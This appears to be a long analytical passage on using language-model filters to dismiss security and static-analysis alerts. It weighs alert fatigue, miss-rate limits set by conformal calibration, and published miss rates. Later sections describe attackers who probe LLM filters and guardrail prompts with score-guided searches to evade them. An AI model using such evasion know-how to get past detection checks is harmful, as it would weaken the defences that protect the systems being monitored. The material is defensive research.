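The model filters out 6 real dangers, but the careful filter leaves about 25 in alerts that nobody reads. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision the uninvestigated rate. In this example, the careful filter has a miss rate of zero but an uninvestigated rate of 49%. It leaves fewer dangers unseen than the model only when reviewers can read more than about 345 of the 392 alerts (88%).

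The model's lead depends heavily on its low miss rate, and the rates in the example come from tests on different code. The test on 200 driver alerts ran both kinds of filter on the same material, and BugLens with GPT-5.5 missed 35% of the bugs and removed 79% of the false alarms. At those rates, 200 reviews would find about 28 dangers with the model and 25 with the careful filter, a small gain given that the model would hide 17 or 18 real dangers. Beyond about 255 reviews, the careful filter would find more.

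An organisation can also pay for more reviews. Reading everything the careful filter keeps takes 300 more reviews than reading everything the model keeps, and it finds 6 more dangers. At 25 dollars a review, each additional danger costs 1,250 dollars to find, which is cheap if missing one would cost a million. For a company with 1,000 alerts and dangers of that size, the example mainly supports hiring reviewers.

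Hiring more people won't help when there are far more alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which corresponded to real attacks. Even at one minute per alert, reading them all would take 50 to 280 people working eight-hour days. Such a centre will leave most alerts unread whether or not it uses a filter, so it needs some way to choose which ones to read.

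A model can make that choice without dismissing any alerts. In the example, the reviewers could read the 92 alerts the model picks, find 44 dangers, and spend their other 108 reviews on the remaining 908 alerts, where they would find about one more. They would do better to run the careful filter first and have the model rank the remaining 392 alerts. They would then find about 46 of the 50 dangers in the same 200 reviews, if the model's error rates stayed the same on the smaller set. Limited time is therefore a good reason to let a model decide what people read first, but removing the rest needs a further reason. The usual one is that reviewers may not stay alert when only about 1 in 150 alerts is real, as is the case among those 908.

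### What developers do with a tool that is often wrong

The best-known figures come from Coverity, whose static analyser had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that problems arise easily when more than 30% of alerts are false. People ignore the tool and miss the real bugs among the false ones. Their distrust also leads them to label complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. If the first three or so reports are wrong, they tend to dismiss the tool. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% of alerts in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. For many years it gave up on checks for concurrency errors, which it could find without much difficulty but could not explain to many of its users.

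*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes stricter limits. Google allows at most 10% "effective false positives" among alerts shown during code review, and none from checks that stop a program from compiling. An effective false positive is an alert after which the developer took no positive action, even if the bug was real. If developers click "Not useful" on too many of an analyser's alerts, Google switches it off until its author improves it. Google removed an earlier tool, FindBugs, from code review in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in it.

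Neither filter in the example would meet these standards. About 52% of the alerts the model keeps are false, as are about 87% of those the careful filter keeps. To reach Coverity's 20% while keeping 44 real dangers, a filter could let through only 11 of the 950 false alarms.

These thresholds are rules of thumb from companies that sold or ran the tools, and Facebook's experience suggests that some of what is blamed on false alarms has other causes. Distefano and colleagues first ran their analyser, Infer, overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of its alerts to developers. They believed that fewer than 20% of its alerts were false, yet the developers fixed almost none. The team then showed the alerts during code review, while developers were still working on the code. The share they fixed rose above 70%, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms. Developers explained that switching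 to an unrelated task takes effort and that an overnight alert may reach someone who has nothing to do with the code, and a company can solve both problems without dismissing any alerts.

Developers also dismiss alerts that are correct. One of Google's checks warned programmers that they were passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the message. A filter tuned to please those developers would have hidden a real mistake that the clearer message let them see.

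People put up with more false alarms when more is at stake. O'Callahan (2017) observed in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that some developer communities now accept high rates of them. Facebook accepts more of them for security and privacy problems than for crashes. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, comments directly on a developer's code only when the type of alert is very reliable. It sends less certain alerts to an on-call security engineer and leaves the rest in a list that security engineers can search. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, and Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have reported but missed. For its most serious bugs, Facebook kept the doubtful alerts and changed who reads them, although it is often cited for tolerating misses.

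### Measured effects on attention

One controlled experiment closely matches the two filters. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at a university judged simulated security alerts about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 86%. The median share of real alerts caught was similar in both groups, at 83% and 86%. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Its precision was also far lower, at 33% compared with 80%, but mostly because fewer of its alerts were real. If both groups had made errors at the same rates, its precision would still have been only about 39%.

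The averages are less reassuring than the medians. Participants caught an average of 78% of the real alerts when half of all alerts were false and 69% when 86% were. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference of that size would erase the careful filter's advantage even if reviewers had unlimited time, because 78% of 44 and 69% of 50 are both about 34. The experiment was too small to settle the question, and it lasted under an hour, so it could not show how months of false alarms affect a professional. If reviewers in the capacity example slowed down as much as the participants did, the time for 200 reviews would cover only about 146 of the careful filter's alerts, and they would find about 19 dangers instead of 25.

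The same paper cites an earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the alarms were false. Experiments therefore best support the attention argument for streams in which fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real, such as the one at the security centre with tens of thousands of alerts a day. The evidence at the false-alarm rates that Coverity worried about comes from testimony rather than experiments.

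Evidence from hospitals covers longer periods. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If the extra reminders caused this, adding a fourth would reduce the total number accepted, because four reminders at 70% of the previous rate produce fewer acceptances than three at the full rate. But the study could not establish the cause, since clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, and accepting a reminder is not always the right decision. Response to new reminders did not decline over the months, so number and repetition seem to matter more than familiarity. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised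 Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that looked at alerts. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse.

### Gaps that attackers can look for

The 12% miss rate applies to bugs that nobody designed to evade the filter. An attacker who learns what the filter tends to dismiss can make an attack look like that, and the filter may miss far more than 12% of such attacks.

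Accepted gaps have built up in Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to it. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances, such as when a backup program legitimately reads the whole disk. Each exclusion is usually sensible when added. But maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because people re-examine a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that would have prompted them to look.

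Exclusions on the only rule covering a particular attack technique lasted about as long as the others, so maintainers did not return sooner to the exclusions that mattered most. Any program able to choose its own file name could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that specify a file path, without special privileges. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also cite Uetz and colleagues, who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a live company network.

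People who accept documented gaps mainly reply that defenders can read the exclusions too. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran sorted the path exclusions by how much each one covers and how hard it is to satisfy. About 12% are broad and open to any program, so a review should start with those. Another 18% are narrow and require special privileges, and maintainers can leave those alone.

### Whether anyone can list a model's gaps

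Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model. It has no line of code that makes it ignore reflection, and its verdict can depend on how a programmer named a variable or worded a comment. Tests may reveal that it often dismisses a certain type of bug, but they don't show exactly which bugs it will dismiss. This limits how far the static-analysis tradition supports model filters. Livshits and his co-authors defended tools with "specific, well-identified unsound choices" and distinguished them from analyses designed without regard to soundness. A model's unaided judgement belongs in the second group.

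Supporters of model filters can answer that analysers are less well documented than this comparison implies. *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021) notes that papers and manuals leave many unsound assumptions unstated, and that a tool's own developers may be unaware of some. A programming error once made Coverity's early research tool ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Even tools built to prove programs correct have such faults. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) compared several analysers on almost 26,000 variants of 1,393 programs and found that some of them wrongly declared certain programs safe.

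Still, once somebody finds a gap in an analyser, a programmer can locate its cause in the code. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which uses language models for much of this work. It runs a program, records the function calls that the analyser failed to predict, and traces each one to its cause in the analyser's code. It then adds a warning there, so that the analyser alerts users when the same pattern recurs. On programs new to CGRizz, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the unsoundness, and the analysers' maintainers have fixed some of the faults it reported. An engineer who learns that a language model dismissed a real bug can change the model's instructions or retrain it, but has no comparable way to find the other bugs that the same weakness affects.

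Supporters of model filters also propose counting the misses instead of trying to list the gaps. Bessey and colleagues remark that missed bugs are usually invisible to a tool's users, because a detector leaves no record of what it failed to report. But the alerts a filter dismisses still exist, so someone can read a sample of them.

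## The case for setting a limit on the miss rate and measuring it

People who hold the third view want the filter to give each alert a danger score, a number that tends to be higher for real dangers than for false alarms. They look at how known dangers score, choose a cut-off, and dismiss only the alerts below it. They don't ask for a proof or for trust in the model's verdict, and they don't need to understand its reasoning. If the scores are poor, the filter removes fewer false alarms, but the limit on misses still holds. That claim depends on a short piece of mathematics and on assumptions that often fail in security work.

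### Fixing one error and reducing the other

The cost rule requires the harm from a miss and the probability that an alert is real, both of which are hard to estimate. Neyman-Pearson classification requires neither. The user sets the highest acceptable rate for one kind of error, then looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, describe a cancer test whose designers limit the share of healthy patients they treat needlessly and then try to miss as few tumours as possible. They add that the two classes can be switched. An alert filter needs the switched version, which limits the miss rate and then removes as many false alarms as possible.

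The method also works when we don't know how common dangers are. Scott and Nowak point out that engineers often have to break machines on purpose to get examples of faults, so the share of faults in their data is a poor estimate of the share in a factory. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a numerical example in which the protected class is half as common as the other, though real dangers are usually much rarer. The classifier that makes the fewest errors overall misclassifies 25.7% of the protected class, while a Neyman-Pearson cut-off keeps that rate at its limit of 5%.

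Somebody still has to choose the limit, and that choice has to take costs into account. Suppose again that a miss costs 1,000,000 dollars and a review 25, and that an operator tolerates a miss rate of 5%. Each real danger that reaches the filter then brings an expected loss of up to 50,000 dollars, as much as 2,000 reviews cost. Even a filter that dismissed every false alarm might not pay for itself unless there were more than 2,000 false alarms for each real danger. When misses cost this much, a 5% limit suits only streams in which dangers are very rare, or organisations that could not have read the alerts anyway. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) includes a checklist for language models that screen research papers, which says that anyone deploying one should fix the tolerated loss of relevant papers in advance and justify it to the people affected.

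### Setting the cut-off from known dangers

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that derive guarantees from the order of scores alone. To apply it here, an operator collects n alerts known to be real dangers, none of which helped to train the model or write its prompt, and has the filter score them. If the tolerated miss rate is a, let

k = a × (n + 1), rounded down

The filter may dismiss an alert only if the alert scores below the known danger with the k-th lowest score. If k is zero, the filter cannot dismiss any alerts. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) applies this rule to web requests with a 5% limit on the miss rate.

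This works because a new danger from the same source as the n known ones is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when they are all ranked by score, lowest first. It scores below the k-th lowest known danger only if it takes one of the first k places, and the chance of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most a. The filter keeps any alert that ties with the cut-off, so ties can only lower the chance. The limit holds regardless of the model's quality, but if the scores were random, the filter would dismiss only about 5% of the false alarms.

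With 40 known dangers, the number used in the test of EVIDENT, and a limit of 5%, k is 2. If the dangers' three lowest scores are 0.08, 0.19 and 0.22, the cut-off is the second of these, 0.19. The filter dismisses an alert that scores 0.15 and keeps one that scores 0.19.

| Known dangers | Limit | a × (n + 1) | Dismiss only alerts scoring below | Chance of missing a new danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
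| 40 | 5% | 2.05 | the second-lowest known danger | at most 2 in 41 (4.9%) |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | the lowest known danger | at most 1 in 100 (1%) |
| 40 | 1% | 0.41 | nothing | 0 |

Strict limits therefore require many known dangers. The miss rate of 1 in 16,000 derived earlier from the cost rule would require at least 15,999 of them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rule to losses of different sizes. An operator could count an overlooked remote takeover as 1 and an overlooked crash as 0.1. The method picks the least strict setting of the filter for which

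(total loss on the known dangers + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ a

Adding the largest possible loss treats the next danger as the worst case. If every miss counts as 1, the formula gives the rule above. With 40 known dangers and a limit of 5%, at most one can be allowed to fall below the cut-off, because (1 + 1)/41 is less than 5% and (2 + 1)/41 is more. Lowering the cut-off must never increase the loss, or the guarantee can fail badly. In a test on marking polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10%, the method missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp area over 1,000 random splits of the data.

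### What an average leaves open

The 5% is an average over many hypothetical operators, each with 40 known dangers. An operator whose known dangers happen to score high will set the cut-off too high and miss more than 5% of dangers for as long as that cut-off stays in place. The chance of this is the probability of getting fewer than k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability a. With 40 known dangers (n) and a limit of 5% (a), it is about 40%. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the mirror image of this formula. A cruder method sets the cut-off so that the observed error just meets the limit. In simulations in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), its true error exceeded the limit about half the time.

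An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5% needs at least 59 known dangers, and with exactly 59 must put the cut-off at the lowest-scoring one. For a limit of 1%, the operator needs 299, in line with the 3/n bound. With fewer dangers, no cut-off chosen from their scores can give that confidence. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if a cut-off at the most extreme known case cannot guarantee the limit, a cut-off at any other known case cannot either. Anyone relying on a single filter to protect something valuable should ask for this stricter version, since low miss rates at other operators would not make up for a high one at their own.

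Neither version vouches for a particular alert. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that such guarantees are statistical and not certificates of correctness.

### Limits that apply to a different share

Several recent systems are designed to keep an error rate below a set limit, but that rate is often not the miss rate. *RetinaGuard* (2026), on eye disease screening, limits unsafe automatic acceptances as a share of all cases. *CORA* (2026) does the same for harmful actions by AI agents that operate phones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a language model compare pairs of answers and limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. The Tencent results from LLM4PFA show how much such error rates can differ from the miss rate.

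| What the 13 missed bugs are a share of | Rate at Tencent | Work that limits a rate of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 real dangers | 12% | Kisielewicz and colleagues |
| All 433 alerts | 3% | *RetinaGuard*, *CORA* |
| The 322 dismissed alerts | 4% | Badshah and colleagues |

A limit on errors as a share of all alerts is the easiest to misread. If 1 alert in 1,000 is real, a filter that dismisses everything makes errors on only 0.1% of alerts, so it meets a 1% limit while missing every danger. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, argues that what such an unconditional limit can certify depends on its structure, so better calibration of one classifier would not change it. The share of dismissed alerts that are real is closer to what the cost rule needs, but it changes whenever dangers become more or less common.

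Only a limit on the miss rate requires calibrating the cut-off on dangers alone. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does this to catch false statements by language models, setting the cut-off using only answers known to be false.

### Getting a score from a language model

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so the scores need not be accurate probabilities. A model that gave 0.99 to every danger and 0.98 to every false alarm would be badly calibrated, but a cutoff between the two scores would separate them perfectly. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) finds that models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated when they screen research abstracts, and often worst in the models that miss least. Poor calibration by itself does not make the filter less accurate.

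Coarse scores make it hard to set the cut-off precisely. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across tens of thousands of emails, Claude gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only 10. So many emails tied that the cut-off could move only in large jumps. The study limited false alarms rather than misses, and at a limit of 1%, GPT-4o caught 56% of the unwanted emails. Averaging three varied runs produced 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73% at the same limit.

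Some providers reveal how probable each possible next word is. The operator can then ask for a yes or no on whether an alert is real, and score the alert by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Badshah and colleagues ask for each comparison twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and average the probabilities, which reduces the model's bias towards whichever answer comes first. With their smallest model, stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, while even the probabilities from a single order did clearly better. A score can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), a probe gave smoother control than stated confidence, which moved in steps.

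Many hosted models don't provide word probabilities. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, note that Anthropic's interface has no setting for them and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. If a model answers only "block" or "allow", there is no score on which to set a threshold, so Jawad and colleagues vary the prompt instead. They generate candidate prompts, test them on attacks set aside for the purpose, and keep the ones whose miss rate is below the limit with high confidence. From those, they choose the prompt that lets through the most harmless text.

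Trying many prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each must meet a higher standard. To support a miss-rate limit of 10% with 90% confidence, a single prompt must catch 22 attacks out of 22. With 20 candidates, the simplest correction raises this to 51 out of 51. When GPT-5.4 mini screened documents for hidden instructions, an unoptimised prompt missed 38% of attacks. The more adaptive of the two optimisation methods tested found prompts that met limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on fresh test data, while letting through 78%, 85% and 89% of harmless documents respectively. The approach works, but even a 10% limit is loose for dangers that cost a million dollars each.

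A simpler alternative is to state in the prompt that misses are worse than false alarms. A prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* says that missing an attack is substantially worse than escalating unnecessarily, and that finding no supporting evidence is not enough to close an alert. Similar wording reduced Codex's misses in the driver test, but nobody could have predicted from the wording how many would remain. An operator can use such a prompt and then measure the miss rate to set a cut-off for the model's scores.

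The system that produces the scores must then stay the same. After any change to the model or prompt, Bista and colleagues advise collecting fresh calibration cases, scoring them and setting a new cut-off. This is difficult with hosted models, some of which have no version number. Recalibrating is worthwhile when a change improves the scores, because better scores let the filter remove more alerts at the same limit. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), training an image model to account for the limit reduced false positives by 23 to 42% on average.

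### Passing uncertain alerts upward

A filter can also hand difficult alerts to a person or a more capable system. Under Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed for machines that read printed characters, a system hands a case over when acting on its best guess has a higher expected cost than the handover. Suppose a filter for web requests can dismiss a request, block it automatically, or send it to a person. Sending it to a person costs $25, blocking a real customer costs $1,000, and missing an attack costs $1,000,000. The filter should then dismiss requests with less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of being attacks, block those with more than a 97.5% chance, and send the rest to a person.

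Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, which language models rarely give. Kisielewicz and colleagues replace them with two measured cut-offs, one from known attacks and one from harmless requests. A request is escalated to a slower, more thorough check if its score fits both groups or neither. Escalating requests that fit neither helps catch unfamiliar attacks, because their scores may fall in a gap between the high scores of known attacks and the low scores of harmless requests. ModernBERT, a small language model trained on known attacks, escalated 57% of cross-site scripting attacks in this way without having seen any in training. Fewer than 1% of harmless requests were escalated or reported as attacks.

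The next stage may be a person, a stronger model or a program analysis such as EVIDENT, and any dangers it misses add to those the filter missed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain model look up evidence before it abstains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about screening research papers, recommends running the model several times, automating only unanimous decisions, and still checking a sample of those, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Letting the model decide when to hand over a case is riskier, since even the cautious version of Codex rarely abstained.

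### Ranking alerts instead of dismissing them

Ranking alerts by how dangerous they look still creates a cut-off, even though it deletes nothing. If people have time for only 200 alerts, the 201st goes unread, just as if the filter had dismissed it. Review capacity sets the cut-off, and nobody has chosen the resulting miss rate.

Li reports that a typical security analyst handles 20 to 30 alerts an hour, or about 200 in an eight-hour day. On a day with 1,000 alerts, one analyst can read the highest-scored fifth. If a detector update raises the number to 5,000, the same analyst can read only the top 4%, and more dangers go unread even though the model and its scores are unchanged. Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this effect with Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. When reviewers could look at 5% of harmless requests, Jev sent them at least 97.6%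 of the attacks in every family. When they could look at only 0.1%, it sent them as few as 82% of the attacks in one family.

A fixed cut-off holds the miss rate steady and lets the workload vary, while a fixed workload does the reverse. Scott and Nowak suggest that an intrusion detector's limit on false alarms may be set to match the resources for investigating them, which is sensible planning but doesn't limit misses. An operator who ranks alerts can still estimate the day's miss rate by noting the score of the last alert anyone read and counting how many known dangers score lower. If 6 of 99 do, the miss rate was about 6%. Ranking is still better than deletion when capacity varies, because reviewers can read further down the list on a quiet day. If a 1% limit leaves 600 alerts and people can read only 200, the operator has to find more reviewers, get better scores or admit that the limit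 no longer holds.

### When new dangers differ from the known ones

Everything so far assumes that new dangers come from the same source as the known ones. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by withholding one family of web attacks at a time from training and from the choice of cut-offs. Path traversal attacks try to reach files that a website never meant to share. Log4Shell is a 2021 vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library. With the limit at 5%, the rule dismissed these shares of the attacks:

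| Source of the scores | Known families | Path traversal, withheld | Log4Shell, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.3% | 2% | 2% |
| Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare | 3.5% | 9% | 3% |
| ModernBERT | 1.2% | 65% | 43% |
| Simple model of letter sequences | 4.7% | 90% | 80% |

On known families, every method in the table stayed within the limit. When path traversal was withheld, ModernBERT's miss rate on it was thirteen times the limit. The difficulty of the attacks doesn't fully explain this, since with a fixed workload ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of the same requests when the family was known and 55.4% when it was withheld. Jev and Clef did far better, but their makers have not fully disclosed their training data, which may include these public attacks. Jev also escalated all 9 exploits published after its release. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

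If the same kinds of danger become more or less common, an operator can correct for the change by giving each known danger a weight that reflects how common its kind is now, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. Weighting can't correct for a kind that is missing from the collection, so there the operator can only calculate how high the miss rate could go. If a tenth of future dangers are of a new kind and the filter dismisses all of them, a 5% limit on the rest gives an overall miss rate of up to 14.5%. The best available test of how a filter might perform on new kinds is to withhold families of attacks, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did, and an operator with labelled attacks can repeat it.

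### Known dangers that are too easy

Subtle dangers are likely to be underrepresented among known dangers because they are harder to find. A filter can make this worse. Suppose an operator resets the cut-off each year to miss 5% of the dangers that reviewers confirmed that year. Reviewers saw only alerts that scored above the old cut-off, so the new cut-off is higher. After the second round, the filter misses 9.75% of all dangers, and after ten rounds about 40%, although the calculated miss rate is 5% every year.

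The fix is to look for dangers outside the alerts the filter kept, such as in a random sample of those it dismissed. Wrong labels are less of a worry. If some of the "known dangers" are really false alarms with low scores, they lower the cut-off, and the filter keeps more alerts than it needs to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows how to correct for mislabelled cases and avoid some of these unnecessary alerts.

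### Weak categories behind a good average

Kisielewicz and colleagues also tried Jev and Clef on 423 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. With the 5% limit, the rule dismissed an average of 5% of them using Jev and 7% using Clef. Among the 35 exploits that bypass a login, it dismissed 23% using Jev and 47% using Clef. Many requests that bypass a login look like ordinary use, and whether a password reset is legitimate can depend on what happened earlier in the application.

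Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an operator can meet separate limits for several categories at once by working out a cut-off for each and applying the strictest one to every alert. Each category then needs its own known dangers, at least 19 for a limit of 5% and 99 for 1%. Thirty-five login bypasses would be enough for the 5% limit. But if some of them score as low as harmless requests, the cut-off has to drop below those scores to meet the limit. The filter will then dismiss very little, and reviewers will get back much of the work it was meant to save them. This method does not protect categories that nobody thought to separate.

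### Attackers who choose what the filter sees

The proof of the conformal rule assumes that a new danger is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past dangers by score. Attackers who can test a filter and adjust their attacks control where those attacks rank, so a limit calibrated on past attacks gives no guarantee, however many of them there were. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that an automated search guided by the model's own scores got a substantial share of attacks past both Jev and Clef.

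Jawad and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover such attackers, but they measured how their prompts performed against them. When attackers could try each attack up to 100 times, two prompts optimised for average performance missed about 80% of the attacks. A prompt certified for a 10% limit missed no more than 7%. A strict limit can therefore leave a useful margin in practice, even when the certificate does not apply.

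If the attacker's possible changes are known and limited, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can restore the guarantee by calibrating on the worst version of each known danger. The guarantee then covers only those changes. Keeping scores private and restricting repeated attempts makes it harder for the attacker to find a change that gets past the filter, but nobody can say in advance how much harder.

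The statistical approach suits ordinary bugs better. A programmer who forgets to check for a null pointer is not trying to get past Tencent's filter, so past bugs are a reasonable guide to future ones if the code and the tools stay similar.

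## How often language models dismiss real bugs

In published tests, language models that judge alerts by reading the code have dismissed from none to more than 80% of the real bugs. This miss rate depends on the model, its instructions, the type of bug and the code, so no single figure applies to language models in general. Some studies don't report the miss rate directly, so readers have to convert their figures before comparing them.

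### Converting published figures into miss rates

Recall refers to only one class of alerts, which researchers call the positive class. If that class is real bugs, a recall of 93% means that the filter kept 93% of them. If it is false alarms, the same figure means that the filter removed 93% of the false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real bugs, if any, the filter also removed.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) uses "recall" in two senses. Its system takes an alert from CodeQL, a widely used analyser, adds the path that the suspect data follows through the code and a short set of rules for that type of vulnerability, and asks a model whether the alert is real. The methods section defines recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities, but the recall of 0.9142 reported for GPT-5 must be the share of false alarms removed. GPT-5 was tested on 58 alerts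 from open-source Java projects, 23 of them real and 35 false. Detecting 21 of the 23 real alerts would give 0.9130 and detecting 22 would give 0.9565, while removing 32 of the 35 false alarms gives 0.9143, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

Finding the misses also requires the precision, which here means the share of dismissed alerts that are false:

real dangers dismissed = false alarms removed × (1 / precision − 1)

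For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the reported recall is 0.943 and the precision 0.868, both for identifying false alarms. The model therefore dismissed about 38 alerts, of which 33 were among the 35 false alarms and 5 were among the 23 real vulnerabilities, a miss rate of 22%. A reader who thought the recall referred to real vulnerabilities would expect a miss rate of about 6%.

Many papers rank filters by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. When false alarms are the positive class, F1 gives equal weight to dismissing a real vulnerability and leaving a false alarm in the queue. This makes F1 a poor way to choose a filter if a missed vulnerability costs a million dollars and a false alarm costs 25.

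### The best filters at Tencent

Du and colleagues report both rates, so their results need little conversion. They highlight that LLM4PFA removed 94 to 98% of false alarms with high recall. These are its results on the 433 Tencent alarms, with some of the simpler methods for comparison:

| Method | Model | Miss rate | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | GPT-4o | 34% | 45% |
| Basic prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 26% |
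| Prompt with worked examples | Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 72% |
| LLM4SA | Claude Opus 4 | 28% | 89% |
| LLM4SA | DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 92% |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 25% | 98% |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen3-Coder | 21% | 98% |
| LLM4PFA | DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 95% |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 94% |

A filter that dismissed alerts at random would have equal miss and removal rates. Simply asking a model whether the alarm was real did barely better than that. LLM4SA, which also gives the model the functions that call the suspect code and the functions that code calls, did much better. LLM4PFA, the path-checking filter described earlier, did best overall.

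The 98% removal rate and the 12% miss rate come from different models. With LLM4PFA, the two models that removed the most false alarms also missed the most bugs. Du and colleagues recommend Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek-R1 for industrial use because companies usually care more about recall. The better of the two has a recall of 88%, below the 90% they say companies expect, and they conclude that some manual review is still necessary. They suggest the filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review. If it replaced the second, a bug would be lost only when a developer and the model both dismissed it, which is much safer than letting the model dismiss alarms alone.

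The models' explanations also cut the time reviewers needed to check an alarm from 10 minutes to about 3, which weakens the case for dismissal. At 75 dollars an hour, a 3-minute review costs 3.75 dollars, so if a miss costs 1,000,000 dollars, the cost rule allows dismissal only when the chance of a real bug is below about 1 in 267,000.

Tencent's ordinary alarms are probably harder to judge than the ones in the test. Du and colleagues left out alarms that reviewers could not resolve and alarms whose surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable, but a working filter would receive both kinds. The mix of bug types also differs. Possible divisions by zero, on which most methods did best, made up 36% of the test but about 10% of the company's recorded warnings. Null-pointer alarms, the hardest type, made up 31% of the test and 52% of the warnings.

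Most of the test alarms involved only short pieces of code, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the strong results. For alarms where every method failed, the function containing the alarm averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than in the test as a whole.

### GPT-5 and 50 real Java alerts

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested models as agents, which can search a project and open its files before giving a verdict. They ran CodeQL on 79 vulnerable versions of open-source Java projects, drew 50 of the 3,426 alerts at random, and judged 19 real and 31 false. They then tested three models on these 50 alerts, running each model in three agent frameworks (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) and also with a single prompt.

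GPT-5 in OpenHands had the highest removal rate, 93.3%. The paper breaks its results down as percentages of all alerts: 58.3% were false alarms that it removed, 4.2% false alarms that it kept, 12.5% real vulnerabilities that it kept, and 25.0% real vulnerabilities that it dismissed. Real vulnerabilities therefore made up 37.5% of the alerts, and GPT-5 dismissed two thirds of them. The percentages fit a total of 48 alerts, so two of the 50 apparently produced no usable verdict. Other rows convert in the same way:

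| Model | Framework | Real vulnerabilities dismissed | False alarms removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aider | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 27 (93%) | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 12 of 18 (67%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | 9 of 19 (47%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Aider | 4 of 19 (21%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 2 of 19 (11%) | 21 of 31 (68%) | 77.8% |
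| DeepSeek Chat | Single prompt | 11 of 19 (58%) | 21 of 31 (68%) | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | OpenHands | 0 of 19 (0%) | 12 of 31 (39%) | 55.8% |

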